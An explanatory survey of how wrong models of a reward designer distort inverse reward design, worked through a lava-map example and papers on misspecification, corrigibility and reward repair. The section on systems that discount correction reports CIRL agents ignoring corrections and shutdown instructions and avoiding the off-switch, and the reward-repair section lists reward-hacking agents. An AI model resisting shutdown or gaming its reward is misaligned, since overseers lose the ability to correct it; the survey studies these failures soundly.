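Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which false models of a person still lead to the right reward. They write f for the assumed model and g for the real one, where each maps a reward to behaviour. The system observes g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward, and looks for a reward R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂). The assumed model is robust to the error if every such R₁ is equivalent to R₂. The definition also requires that f gives the right answer when it is the real model, and that the person never does anything f rules out.

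"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. A model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error under either standard. The noisily rational model finds the right best policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often in each situation. But it recovers the full ranking only if the person's behaviour has exactly the assumed form, apart from the value of β.

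The forgetful designer illustrates the weaker standard if we treat each map as one choice between two proxies. If the system could consider every lava weight, it would infer one below −0.5, and so take the detour, as long as she remembered lava on more than half the maps. If it could consider only the three weights in the table, it would go wrong once she forgot lava on 32% of the maps. Restricting the hypothesis space can therefore make inference less tolerant of error.

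Skalse and Abate's result that any error in β is harmless is compatible with the damage a wrong β does on the lava map, because the theorem assumes unlimited data from a person whose noise really has the assumed form, and rewards that can be scaled. If the designer's real β is 1 and the system assumes 2, it can explain her choices exactly by halving both of her weights, which keeps their ratio the same. In our example the step penalty is fixed at −0.25, so the best fit is a lava weight of −1.25. The agent still takes the detour on the lava map, but elsewhere it would walk only five extra steps to avoid lava instead of eight. The theorem's conditions also don't prevent harm when the designer makes one systematic mistake in a single proxy.

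If the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics (which state follows each action) are wrong, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward will even have the right optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced equivalence between rewards with a distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when their rankings are opposite. They proved that, however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This contradicted their 2022 expectation that nearly correct values would give nearly correct rewards.

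Because of potential-based shaping, even a tiny error in the discount factor can hide a large preference. Suppose the system assumes a discount factor of 0.96 and the real one is 0.95. A term that adds 0.96 times the potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one makes no difference to an agent that discounts at 0.96, so the system can't infer whether the reward contains it. For an agent that discounts at 0.95, the term is worth an extra 10 whenever the agent enters a state with a potential of 1,000, and the potential can be arbitrarily large. Errors in the dynamics work similarly, through rewards that cancel on average only if the assumed probabilities are right.

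Their broadest theorem concerns small changes in behaviour. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from rewards with nearly opposite rankings. For example, a designer who slightly likes lava and one who slightly dislikes it will behave almost alike, so a small modelling error can make the system mistake one for the other. The distance they use to compare rewards ignores how strongly people care, so it treats this as the worst possible mistake. Judged by the designer's own reward, however, the mistake does little harm because both preferences are weak. The theorem also applies only when the set of possible rewards includes preferences this close to indifference. If there are limits on how weak and how strong preferences can be, the noisily rational model tolerates some change in behaviour, though perhaps very little.

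### When small model errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, but it begins with a worst case. It studies systems that pick the single best-fitting reward from demonstrations, and it measures the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and predicted behaviour. The paper shows that when actions are continuous, a model can match a person's behaviour almost exactly and still lead to a very wrong reward.

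In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ near 0 favours low actions while one near 1 favours high actions. The person's θ is almost 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny interval of actions around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, she rarely acts there and the model's overall error is negligible. But if the only action in the data is 1, the system infers that θ is near 1. (Hong and colleagues state that the squared error can always exceed half of its largest possible value. If the inferred θ is in the middle of its range, a quarter is the most it can reach.)

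They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the system observed. But a forgetful designer comes close. Suppose she hates lava, almost always chooses well, and forgets lava on one map in a hundred, while the system assumes β = 10. The divergence between her choices and the model is only 0.09. But under the model, the chance of such a slip is about one in three million, so when the system receives the one proxy that leaves out lava, it gives her true weight a probability of 0.000015%. If the model allowed for a 1% chance of forgetting, that probability would be 0.5%. On the other 99 maps, the system draws the right conclusion about the danger of lava.

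The hopeful result averages over such lucky and unlucky data. It requires the likelihood to be strongly log-concave, which means that its logarithm curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere as the reward parameter changes. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence of the model.

A better model of the person therefore lowers the upper bound on the reward error. Roughly, the condition holds if an action that becomes less attractive as the parameter rises never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not between those values.

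For the two proxies on the lava map, with lava weights between −2 and +2 and β = 2, the multiplier 2/c is about 75. The squared error can't exceed 16 anyway, so the guarantee is informative only when the divergence is below 0.21. At β = 10 the multiplier is over a billion, which makes the guarantee useless. On a map without lava, c is zero, so there is no guarantee about the lava weight.

The condition also has to hold for the real designer. A designer who never thinks of lava writes a proxy that omits it, whatever her lava weight is, so her real likelihood is flat in that weight and lacks the required curvature. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the designers whose blind spots cause the worst inferences.

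Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grids where a simulated person weighed a goal of unknown value against a closer, safer stopping place. Some of these simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others undervalued later rewards. The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player lands a spacecraft and the system has to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged the effect of their thrusters, and others had not finished learning the game. In all of these tests, small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward.

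For a test on human data, the researchers collected landings from ten people and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the system's model of the player step by step, from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy, and the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the system had to infer only one number, and each step moved the model straight toward the truth. A researcher improving a model of reward designers has no such direct path, and a change that predicts people better may even make the inferred reward worse, as Milli and Dragan's example shows.

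### The pessimistic and optimistic readings

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward error by the squared distance between parameters. On the lava map, for example, weights of −0.6 and −0.4 are close together but lead to different routes, while −2 and −20 are far apart but lead to the same one. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and do not establish when strong log-concavity holds.

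The two groups appear to disagree most directly about discounting, but their results are compatible because they allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence between real and predicted behaviour is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that no error is small enough to be safe. In Hong and colleagues' grid experiments, only the goal's value was unknown, so the reward could not include a large hidden shaping term. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows any reward, and they acknowledge that a restricted set might avoid the problem if it still contained the true reward.

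The proportional limit is also loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of up to 500, compared with 0.86 for the forgetful designer. Support for the optimistic case therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

Inverse reward design usually considers weighted sums of a few features, so Skalse and Abate's counterexamples are less of a threat. The optimistic reading is then reasonable for errors that change all predictions a little, such as a slightly wrong β. It is much less reasonable for omissions, which make the designer model wrong about the choice the system observes. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their limit when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it.

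### From behaviour to written rewards

The trajectory shortcut turns a proxy into demonstrations, so a wrong model of the designer becomes a wrong model of a demonstrator, and the results above apply. For example, an error in the assumed test map becomes an error in the assumed dynamics of the environment. Skalse and Abate found that this is among the errors to which reward inference from demonstrations is least robust.

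But these theorems apply imperfectly to proxy rewards. They describe a system that has observed a person's complete policy, while a proxy gives the system only one agent's behaviour on a few maps. A demonstrator also makes errors in individual actions, whereas a designer makes them when writing the reward, which the agent may then follow perfectly.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 definition of robustness is more general than their theorems, since f and g can turn a reward into any kind of data, including a written proxy. They also prove that if a model is not robust to some error, no model computed from it is robust to the corresponding error. This applies to models of which proxies people write, so converting the proxy into behaviour doesn't protect the system from a false designer model.

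### Four tests of harm

A wrong assumption does less harm if it makes the system give too much or too little weight to evidence for the true reward than if it turns neutral evidence into evidence against it. The second kind of error occurs when the system wrongly assumes that the test map contains lava. To tell the two apart, we can compare the likelihood of the proxy under the true reward and under each alternative, first with the correct assumption and then with the wrong one. If the favoured reward changes, the wrong assumption has changed the direction of the evidence. An exaggerated β doesn't change the direction on the lava map, but it makes any existing error in direction worse.

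A wrong assumption does more harm when it gives the true reward zero probability, because no evidence can then raise it. A reward that starts with a small probability can still recover. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) connects this to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken. Giving every reward some prior probability applies his advice to reward inference.

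A wrong assumption does more harm when it leads to an error shared by all the proxies. A designer's independent mistakes tend to cancel as proxies accumulate, provided the designer is right often enough that the true reward remains the closest hypothesis. Errors from a missing sensor or a wrong record of the test maps affect every proxy, so they don't cancel.

A wrong assumption does more harm when the planner's decision depends on a hypothesis that the assumption has made improbable. A planner that samples n rewards from the posterior misses a reward of probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 samples, it misses the true lava weight 58% of the time when the system wrongly assumes that the test map has lava, but only 0.03% of the time when the system has the correct map. For a 95% chance of including the true weight, the planner needs 8 samples from the correct posterior and 111 from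 the wrong one. After three proxies from a designer whose screen draws lava as dirt, it needs about 38,500 samples. Drawing more samples is a practical remedy only for moderate errors.

Ruling out the true reward does no harm if one of the remaining rewards leads to the same action. On the lava map, any weight below −0.5 would make a cautious planner take the detour.

The table applies these tests to the running examples, with β = 2 except where it gives another value.

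| Wrong assumption | Effect on the evidence | Probability of the truth | Shared by all proxies? | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β too high, designer forgot lava | exaggerates misleading evidence | 0.00000015 at β = 10 | yes, but random slips can cancel | cautious planner crosses lava |
| β too low | weakens evidence | stays closer to the prior | yes, so learning is slower | mostly needless detours |
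| Perfect planner assumed, agent was a slow learner | makes a training bonus look like a preference | 0.7% at β = 10 | yes, for the same learner | agent seeks out the beacon |
| Lava imagined on the test map | turns no evidence into evidence against the truth | 2.7% | yes, if the error is in the shared record | cautious planner often crosses lava |
| Lava overlooked on the test map | removes evidence | stays at 33% | yes, if the error is in the shared record | cautious planner detours, averaging planner may cross |
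| Choice set includes a penalty she couldn't write | turns no evidence into evidence against the truth | 2.7% | yes, until she gets a sensor | cautious planner often crosses lava |
| Choice set omits options she had | removes evidence, and can mislead if she erred | at least the prior if she chose perfectly | often | usually needless detours |
| Lava feature missing | allows no evidence about lava | 0 | yes | every planner ignores lava |
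| Superfluous feature included | spreads evidence over more weights | above 0 | yes | cautious planner makes needless detours |

The test results can't be combined into a single score. A missing lava feature may not distort any evidence, but every planner will still fail because none of the remaining candidate rewards favors the detour around the lava. Setting β too high may do no harm for years if the designer chooses well, but it can then make a single oversight almost impossible to correct.

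### Systems that discount correction

A designer who sees her agent heading for lava can tell it to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that a system uncertain about what she wants has a reason to obey, because her instruction is evidence of what she wants. But if the system misinterpreted her proxy reward because its model of her is wrong, it may misinterpret her correction for the same reason.

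Suppose the agent announces the direct route, and the designer tells it to take the detour instead. The system interprets her correction with the usual formula at β = 2 and maximises the average reward. If it starts from equal probabilities, one correction raises the probability that the lava weight is −2 to 78%, and the agent takes the detour. If it starts from the posterior computed on the wrong assumption that the test map had lava, one correction raises that probability only to 18%. The average lava weight is then −0.31, which isn't low enough to justify the detour, so the agent crosses the lava despite the correction. The agent changes its route only after a second correction. After three proxies from the designer whose screen hid the lava, it needs six corrections. If the system has no lava feature, it treats every correction as a slip, and no number of corrections changes the route.

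Carey (2017) makes the general argument in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a system pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In Carey's example, a parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action earns 2 − 52θ, which is 2 when θ is 0 and −50 when θ is 1, while a safe action earns 1. The person knows θ and recommends an action.

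In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign and the system calculates the risky reward as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends and whatever it believes about θ. A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey, because shutting down earns nothing and continuing seems to earn at least 2. In 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and the system has the faulty reward, so it loses 50. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is about −1.05.

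If the programmers instead force the system to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can recommend the safe action and then shut down any system that ignores her. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. But a faulty system has a reason to avoid the state in which the instruction is available, if it can. Giving a system a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Carey also tries making the system indifferent to shutdown, but it will still avoid the shutdown button if doing so brings even a trivial benefit.

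The guarantees in the off-switch work don't cover these cases because they assume the system has the correct posterior. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the prior or the reward model is wrong. He thinks such systems could still be described within CIRL.

Carey's examples show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. The result depends on the numbers he chose. With the same rewards and no shutdown button, the average would be positive if fewer than about 5.9% of systems had the sign error. A sign error is also an extreme case, although he argues that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause the same problem.

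*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) offers one possible answer. The system obeys for a trial period, then acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted the person's instructions well. Otherwise it keeps obeying. Carey replies that a model can pass this trial and still be wrong. If the system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it treats them as the same action. It will predict perfectly that the person chooses that action, then carry out the bad version every time.

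*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says the underlying dispute is over whether treating shutdown as evidence is a feature or a bug. The argument for a feature is that people sometimes give mistaken instructions, and a system with the correct posterior does at least as well on average if it departs from them when it expects to do better. Carey objects that a shutdown button is most needed when the posterior is wrong.

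Later work supports part of each position. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system will follow shutdown instructions if, among other conditions, it knows the person's values from its observations and the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed. It also concludes that these guarantees hold only in restricted circumstances and that CIRL systems can often fail to follow shutdown instructions. A false designer model is most likely to violate the condition that the system knows the person's values.

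## Detecting a wrong designer model and limiting the damage

A system with a false designer model also misreads the designer's corrections, so it would be better to detect the error from her proxy rewards than to rely on those corrections. This works only if her proxies are improbable under the model, and with some of the most harmful errors, the false model still predicts them well.

### What a designer's proxies can reveal

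The clearest sign of a wrong designer model is a proxy to which the model gives zero probability, such as a lava penalty from a designer who was assumed to have no lava sensor. If β is finite and the assumed choice set includes everything she could write, the model gives every proxy some probability, so the system can only check how improbable her proxy was.

The designer who hates lava (w = −2) tested on a map without any, but the system assumes that her map had lava. At β = 2 and with equal priors, the silent proxy has an average probability of 59% under this assumption, so receiving it gives no reason to suspect that the assumption is wrong. For the designer whose program drew lava as dirt, three silent proxies in a row have a probability of 46%. They are the most probable of the eight possible sequences, even though they almost rule out her true weight.

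Random slips are easier to notice. If the system assumes β = 10 and a designer leaves out lava on five of ten lava maps, the probability of that record is about one in a billion. No lava weight explains it, so the system can conclude that β is too high or that something else in the model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues use the same kind of misfit when they infer a low β from input that no hypothesis explains.

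### When two sources disagree

A second source of evidence can reveal an error that the first doesn't. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says that she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from what she says may be sure that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices may be sure that she prefers cake. At least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Alice may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in at weak moments.

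The usual way to combine two sources is to multiply their likelihoods. Suppose the designer who hates lava writes the silent proxy because she has no lava sensor, and then demonstrates the detour. The system wrongly assumes that she could have penalised lava, and it uses β = 10 for both sources.

| Evidence | w = −2 (true) | w = 0 | w = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent proxy alone | 0.000015% | 50% | 50% |
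| Demonstrated detour alone | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| Both, multiplied | 0.005% | 99.995% | almost 0 |

The system becomes almost certain that she doesn't mind lava, although her demonstration alone had put the probability of that below 1%. Every weight makes at least one of the two signals improbable, and the pair is just least improbable under a weight of 0. Averaged over the three weights, the pair had a probability of only 0.2%. That should have been a warning, but it doesn't show in the posterior, because computing the posterior divides by this average.

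Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the system to become less certain in such cases. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, starts from two reward functions, each written by a person or inferred from a separate source. It produces a distribution over compromises between them, and draws each compromise in three steps:

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent that pursues the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent that pursues the second.
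3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that leads an agent to the same average feature totals as that set.

The method thus mixes behaviours and not weights. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the average feature totals under the two inputs, an agent that follows any reward in the result has totals of αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂ for some α between 0 and 1. Its true reward is therefore

w · [αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂] = α(w · φ₁) + (1 − α)(w · φ₂),

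a weighted average of what the two inputs would earn, and an average can't be lower than the lower of the two. On the lava map the silent proxy earns −3 and the penalising one −1.5, so every compromise earns something in between.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible guarantee for following rewards from a combined distribution, but it only limits the damage to what the worse input would cause. It also holds only in the environment where the system simulated the behaviours, and only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features and the agent acts with the same amount of noise that step 3 assumes.

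The drawback of this guarantee is that the result leaves out behaviour that neither input would have led to. The researchers show this in a small kitchen where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One input gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The agent avoids actions that would stop it pursuing other rewards in the distribution. With the method above, it makes dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. If each weight might be wrong independently of the others, both 3s could be mistakes, and the agent should have kept the flour. A variant of the method draws each weight from either input, which allows for a reward of 1 for pasta and 0 for cake and toast, so its agent keeps the flour. Whether keeping the flour is sensible or needlessly cautious depends on how the inputs went wrong, and the system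 has no information about that.

Ordinary Bayesian combination can be too cautious. In the same kitchen, when both inputs favoured cake, multiplying likelihoods with bell-shaped errors still left about a 22% chance that the person disliked cake, and the agent didn't bake one. All these results come from toy experiments with five random seeds and no human participants.

No method of this kind helps when both sources miss the same thing. A designer whose program draws lava as dirt will leave lava out of her reward and steer through it when she demonstrates the task in that program. Both inputs then lead to the direct route through the lava, and so does every compromise between them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a problem when the inputs agree on something undesirable, because it is designed to preserve whatever they agree on. A demonstration on the real floor,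 where the designer can see the lava, would be a better second source than one in the same program.

### Choosing from a known menu

Some remedies avoid a doubtful assumption instead of testing it. In active inverse reward design, the system offers the designer a short menu of reward functions, so it doesn't have to infer her choice set. She can also look at the behaviour each reward produces, which makes her expectations about the agent less important.

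Mindermann and colleagues choose the menu by how much her answer should reveal about the true reward:

gain(menu) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

where H is entropy and the average runs over the true rewards that are still plausible. The first term is high when the system can't predict her answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew her true reward, since a question that she would answer at random is unpredictable but useless.

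On the map with the flag, at β = 2 and equal priors, a menu of the silent proxy and the flag bonus has a gain of 0.67 bits, compared with 0.59 for a menu of the silent proxy and the lava penalty. A designer who hates lava would hardly ever choose the bonus, but her refusal is informative, and she doesn't need a lava sensor to answer.

A designer's choice from a long menu reveals little beyond her favourite. With three proxies, a designer who never errs can give only three answers to the full menu, whereas questions about pairs can establish which of the six possible rankings is hers. Checking every menu would take too long, so the system builds one by repeatedly adding the reward that increases the gain most. In the simulations, this method did as well as a search through 10,000 random menus.

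Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-shopping task with 100 flights and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects, asking 20 questions in each experiment. They measured regret in 100 new environments. Menus chosen by the rule led to substantially lower regret than random menus or ordinary inverse reward design, which left too much uncertainty about the true reward. The simulated designers followed the assumed model exactly, with β = 0.5, so these results don't show how well the method works when β is wrong.

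In one experiment, a different assumption was wrong because the system modeled the reward only as a weighted sum of features, while the true reward included interactions between them. The system's uncertainty fell, but its regret was still high. Better menus therefore don't correct a wrong hypothesis space or make up for a hazard missing from the training environment.

### Repairing the proxy through comparisons

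A system can also treat the proxy as a first draft. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction g for individual transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows):

repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an existing controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. A person chooses the trajectory she prefers in each pair. The system then fits g to all the choices so far, retrains the agent and repeats the process. The method requires no information about why she wrote the proxy, where she tested it or what else she could have written.

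Many corrections can fit the same answers, so the method adds two penalties. One keeps the correction g small on pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The other applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and keeps g small on the trajectory the person preferred, so the system mainly lowers the reward of the rejected one. This suits proxies that assign too much reward, which the researchers consider the usual cause of reward hacking. Both penalties fade over time, in case the proxy has other faults.

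On the lava map, the silent proxy gives the direct route −1 and the detour −1.5. If the reference policy takes the detour and the designer prefers it, g has to lower the reward of the direct route by more than 0.5. But a single comparison doesn't show that lava is the reason for the preference, so the system could instead lower the reward of another cell on that route, and the agent would then still cross lava elsewhere.

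The researchers used four environments with known reward hacking:

- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules even when infections are low.
- In a diabetes simulator, the proxy puts the cost of treatment first, and the agent sacrifices the patient's health.
- On a simulated motorway, the proxy rewards average speed, and the automated cars block a slip road so that others can't merge.
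- In a grid world with tomatoes to water, standing at the sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, and the agent never waters them all.

After two rounds of repair, the method beat every alternative in three of the environments and matched the best one on the motorway. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone and learning a correction without the two penalties. By the end, the method matched or beat all of them, and its agents outperformed the reference policy in every environment. It also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. Each result is an average of three runs.

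Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the person compares every pair of trajectories without error, judging each by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. It also assumes that the repaired reward agrees with all her answers. The experiments don't meet these conditions because they used simulated, noisy answers based on total reward.

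Reward repair can't correct a fault that never appears in the trajectories. If there is no lava where the agent trains, or the person can't recognise it, the repaired reward will still omit it. The method also returns a single reward rather than a posterior, so a risk-averse planner has no estimate of uncertainty to use. In the diabetes task, training an agent on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair process eventually worsened its performance.

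### Asking about what a person neglected

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) focus their questions on features that a person handled carelessly. They diagnose neglected and irrelevant features as in their earlier method, but the robot now asks the person to compare two trajectories instead of asking for new demonstrations.

Before asking the person a question, the robot revises its estimates of the feature weights. It keeps the estimates for features the person taught well, discards those for neglected features so that every weight for them is equally plausible, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It then picks the most informative comparison to ask about. These comparisons mostly concern the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

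In simulations with a robot arm, ten demonstrations and one or two neglected features, editing the prior improved the reward score over ordinary question selection by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, with a largest gain of 30.8%. Naming the feature helped at first, but when only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked early and then declined. This is because a person who attends only to distance from a laptop reveals nothing about how to trade that distance against keeping a cup upright.

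Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks in every condition. The edited prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study tested the questions without testing how to identify those features.

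This evidence comes from demonstrations, but the lava example suggests why editing the prior could also help with written rewards. If the system that assumed the wrong map had first treated lava as neglected and restored equal probabilities, one correction would have raised the probability of −2 to 78% instead of 18%.

This method depends on the robot correctly diagnosing how each feature was taught. If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it throws away good information. If it mistakes a neglected feature for an irrelevant one, it begins with strong confidence that the feature doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that such errors carry through. As with the earlier method, the robot can't ask about a feature missing from its list.

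### Learning the designer model from examples

All these methods assume some formula for how people choose. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) replaces that formula with examples of behaviour from many tasks whose rewards are already known. It uses them to train a neural network to predict the reward of any given state from a person's behaviour. This can work even when the person is short-sighted, clumsy or only pointing at what she wants, as long as the network was trained on the same kind of behaviour.

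In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it at a goal. The system received only gestures towards the goal, none of which picked up the object. An agent trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an agent trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the gestures made no progress.

These results took a lot of data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. When the demonstrations were deliberately misleading, cutting the data to 80 tasks and 100 labelled states reduced the score from 0.93 to 0.50 on tasks where the arm only had to reach the goal, and from 0.78 to 0.02 on tasks where it had to pick up the object. Where the labelled states didn't cover everything the agent might do, the inferred reward sometimes contained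 new loopholes.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the system infers the average reward given the behaviour, and that no method can do better on average. The central assumption is that the people it meets later behave like those in the training data. Behaviour alone isn't enough to infer the reward, because many combinations of reward and human model explain the same actions. The extra information has to come from an assumed human model or, as here, from known rewards.

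For written rewards, the training data would have to pair proxies with the true rewards of the people who wrote them. Collecting it has the same problem as calibrating β, because giving designers a true reward that mentions lava reminds them of lava. The network would then learn from designers who seldom forget lava, and would infer the wrong reward when a designer does forget it. The training data would also not cover a new designer with different sensors or test maps.

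The theorem's standard of success also excludes caution, because an agent that follows the average reward takes no account of the uncertainty around it.

### Averaging over several designer models

When the system doesn't know which designer model is right, it can keep several. With P(m) as the prior probability of model m, the posterior becomes

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · Σ P(m) P(w̃ | w, m)

where the sum runs over the models. Giving a 10% probability to a missing sensor or a shared blind spot, as in the earlier examples, is averaging of this kind.

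The proxies may not show which designer model is right. Suppose the system assigns 10% probability to a designer with a blind spot, who omits lava everywhere, and 90% to the standard model with β = 2. The probability of the blind spot rises to 20% after three proxies that omit lava and 25% after ten, but stays below 40% even after a hundred, because a designer who likes lava would write almost the same proxies. The protection therefore comes mostly from the prior, which can include the blind spot only if someone has thought of it.

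Averaging becomes less useful if none of the models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call the standard procedure flawed in that situation. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) explains that it can put nearly all its weight on a few candidates, which is closer to selecting a model than combining several. This happens with the designer who hates lava but forgets it on half her maps. Suppose the system averages over β = 0.5 and β = 2, starting with equal weights. After forty proxies, twenty from maps where she remembered lava and twenty from maps where she forgot it, β = 0.5 has 99% of the weight. The system then assigns a 92% probability to her not minding lava and 8% to her hating it.

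Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the model weights that best predict data the models haven't used. But in reward inference, the system can check predictions of the designer's proxies, not of her true reward. Milli and Dragan showed that a model that predicts people better can be worse at inferring what they want.

### Giving the evidence less weight

A more general hedge is to trust the whole likelihood less, by raising it to a power η between 0 and 1:

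P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃ | w)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the system learns nothing. In the trajectory shortcut, β already has this role. The table compares the probability of a lava weight of −2 under this hedge, at η = 0.25, with the probability from averaging over the standard model and a 10% chance of a blind spot. The standard model uses β = 2.

| Proxies received | Standard model | η = 0.25 | Averaging |
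|---|---|---|---|
| One silent | 2.7% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Three silent | 0.008% | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| One penalising | 78% | 50% | 78% |

Lowering η helps against errors nobody has thought of, but it also weakens good evidence. Averaging helps only with the errors included in the models being averaged, but it leaves good evidence intact, because a designer with the blind spot could never have written the penalising proxy. Misleading evidence still favours the wrong reward, as it does with a lower β.

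*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows how much a lower η can help. In its simplest experiment, about half the data points scatter around zero and the rest lie exactly on it, while the model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. A flat line at zero, one of the simplest curves available, predicts best and has substantial prior probability. Ordinary Bayesian averaging still moves towards more and more complicated curves as data accumulate, and its predictions become poor. A well-chosen η, in one case about 0.4, makes them good again.

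Choosing η is harder. The usual Bayesian method of learning it gives a value close to 1, because it assumes the model is correct, and η is meant to guard against the model being wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes instead tries a range of values. For each value, it predicts every observation from the earlier ones and adds up the errors. The error for each observation is the average error of the individual hypotheses in the posterior, rather than the error of their combined prediction. This penalises a posterior spread over hypotheses that predict well only in combination. SafeBayes then picks the η with the lowest total error.

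*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) finds that η can affect predictions in small samples but makes no meaningful difference in moderate to large ones. This is compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's result, because the 2024 paper assumes enough data for the posterior to concentrate, and the failure they found occurs when it doesn't. A designer who writes one or two proxies provides only a small sample, so η could matter a good deal in her case.

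But SafeBayes can't choose η from so little data. With one proxy, the only prediction comes from the prior, which is the same for every η, and the algorithm breaks ties by taking the largest value, 1. With three silent proxies from the designer whose screen hides lava, it also picks η = 1, because the false model predicts each proxy better when the earlier ones are given more weight.
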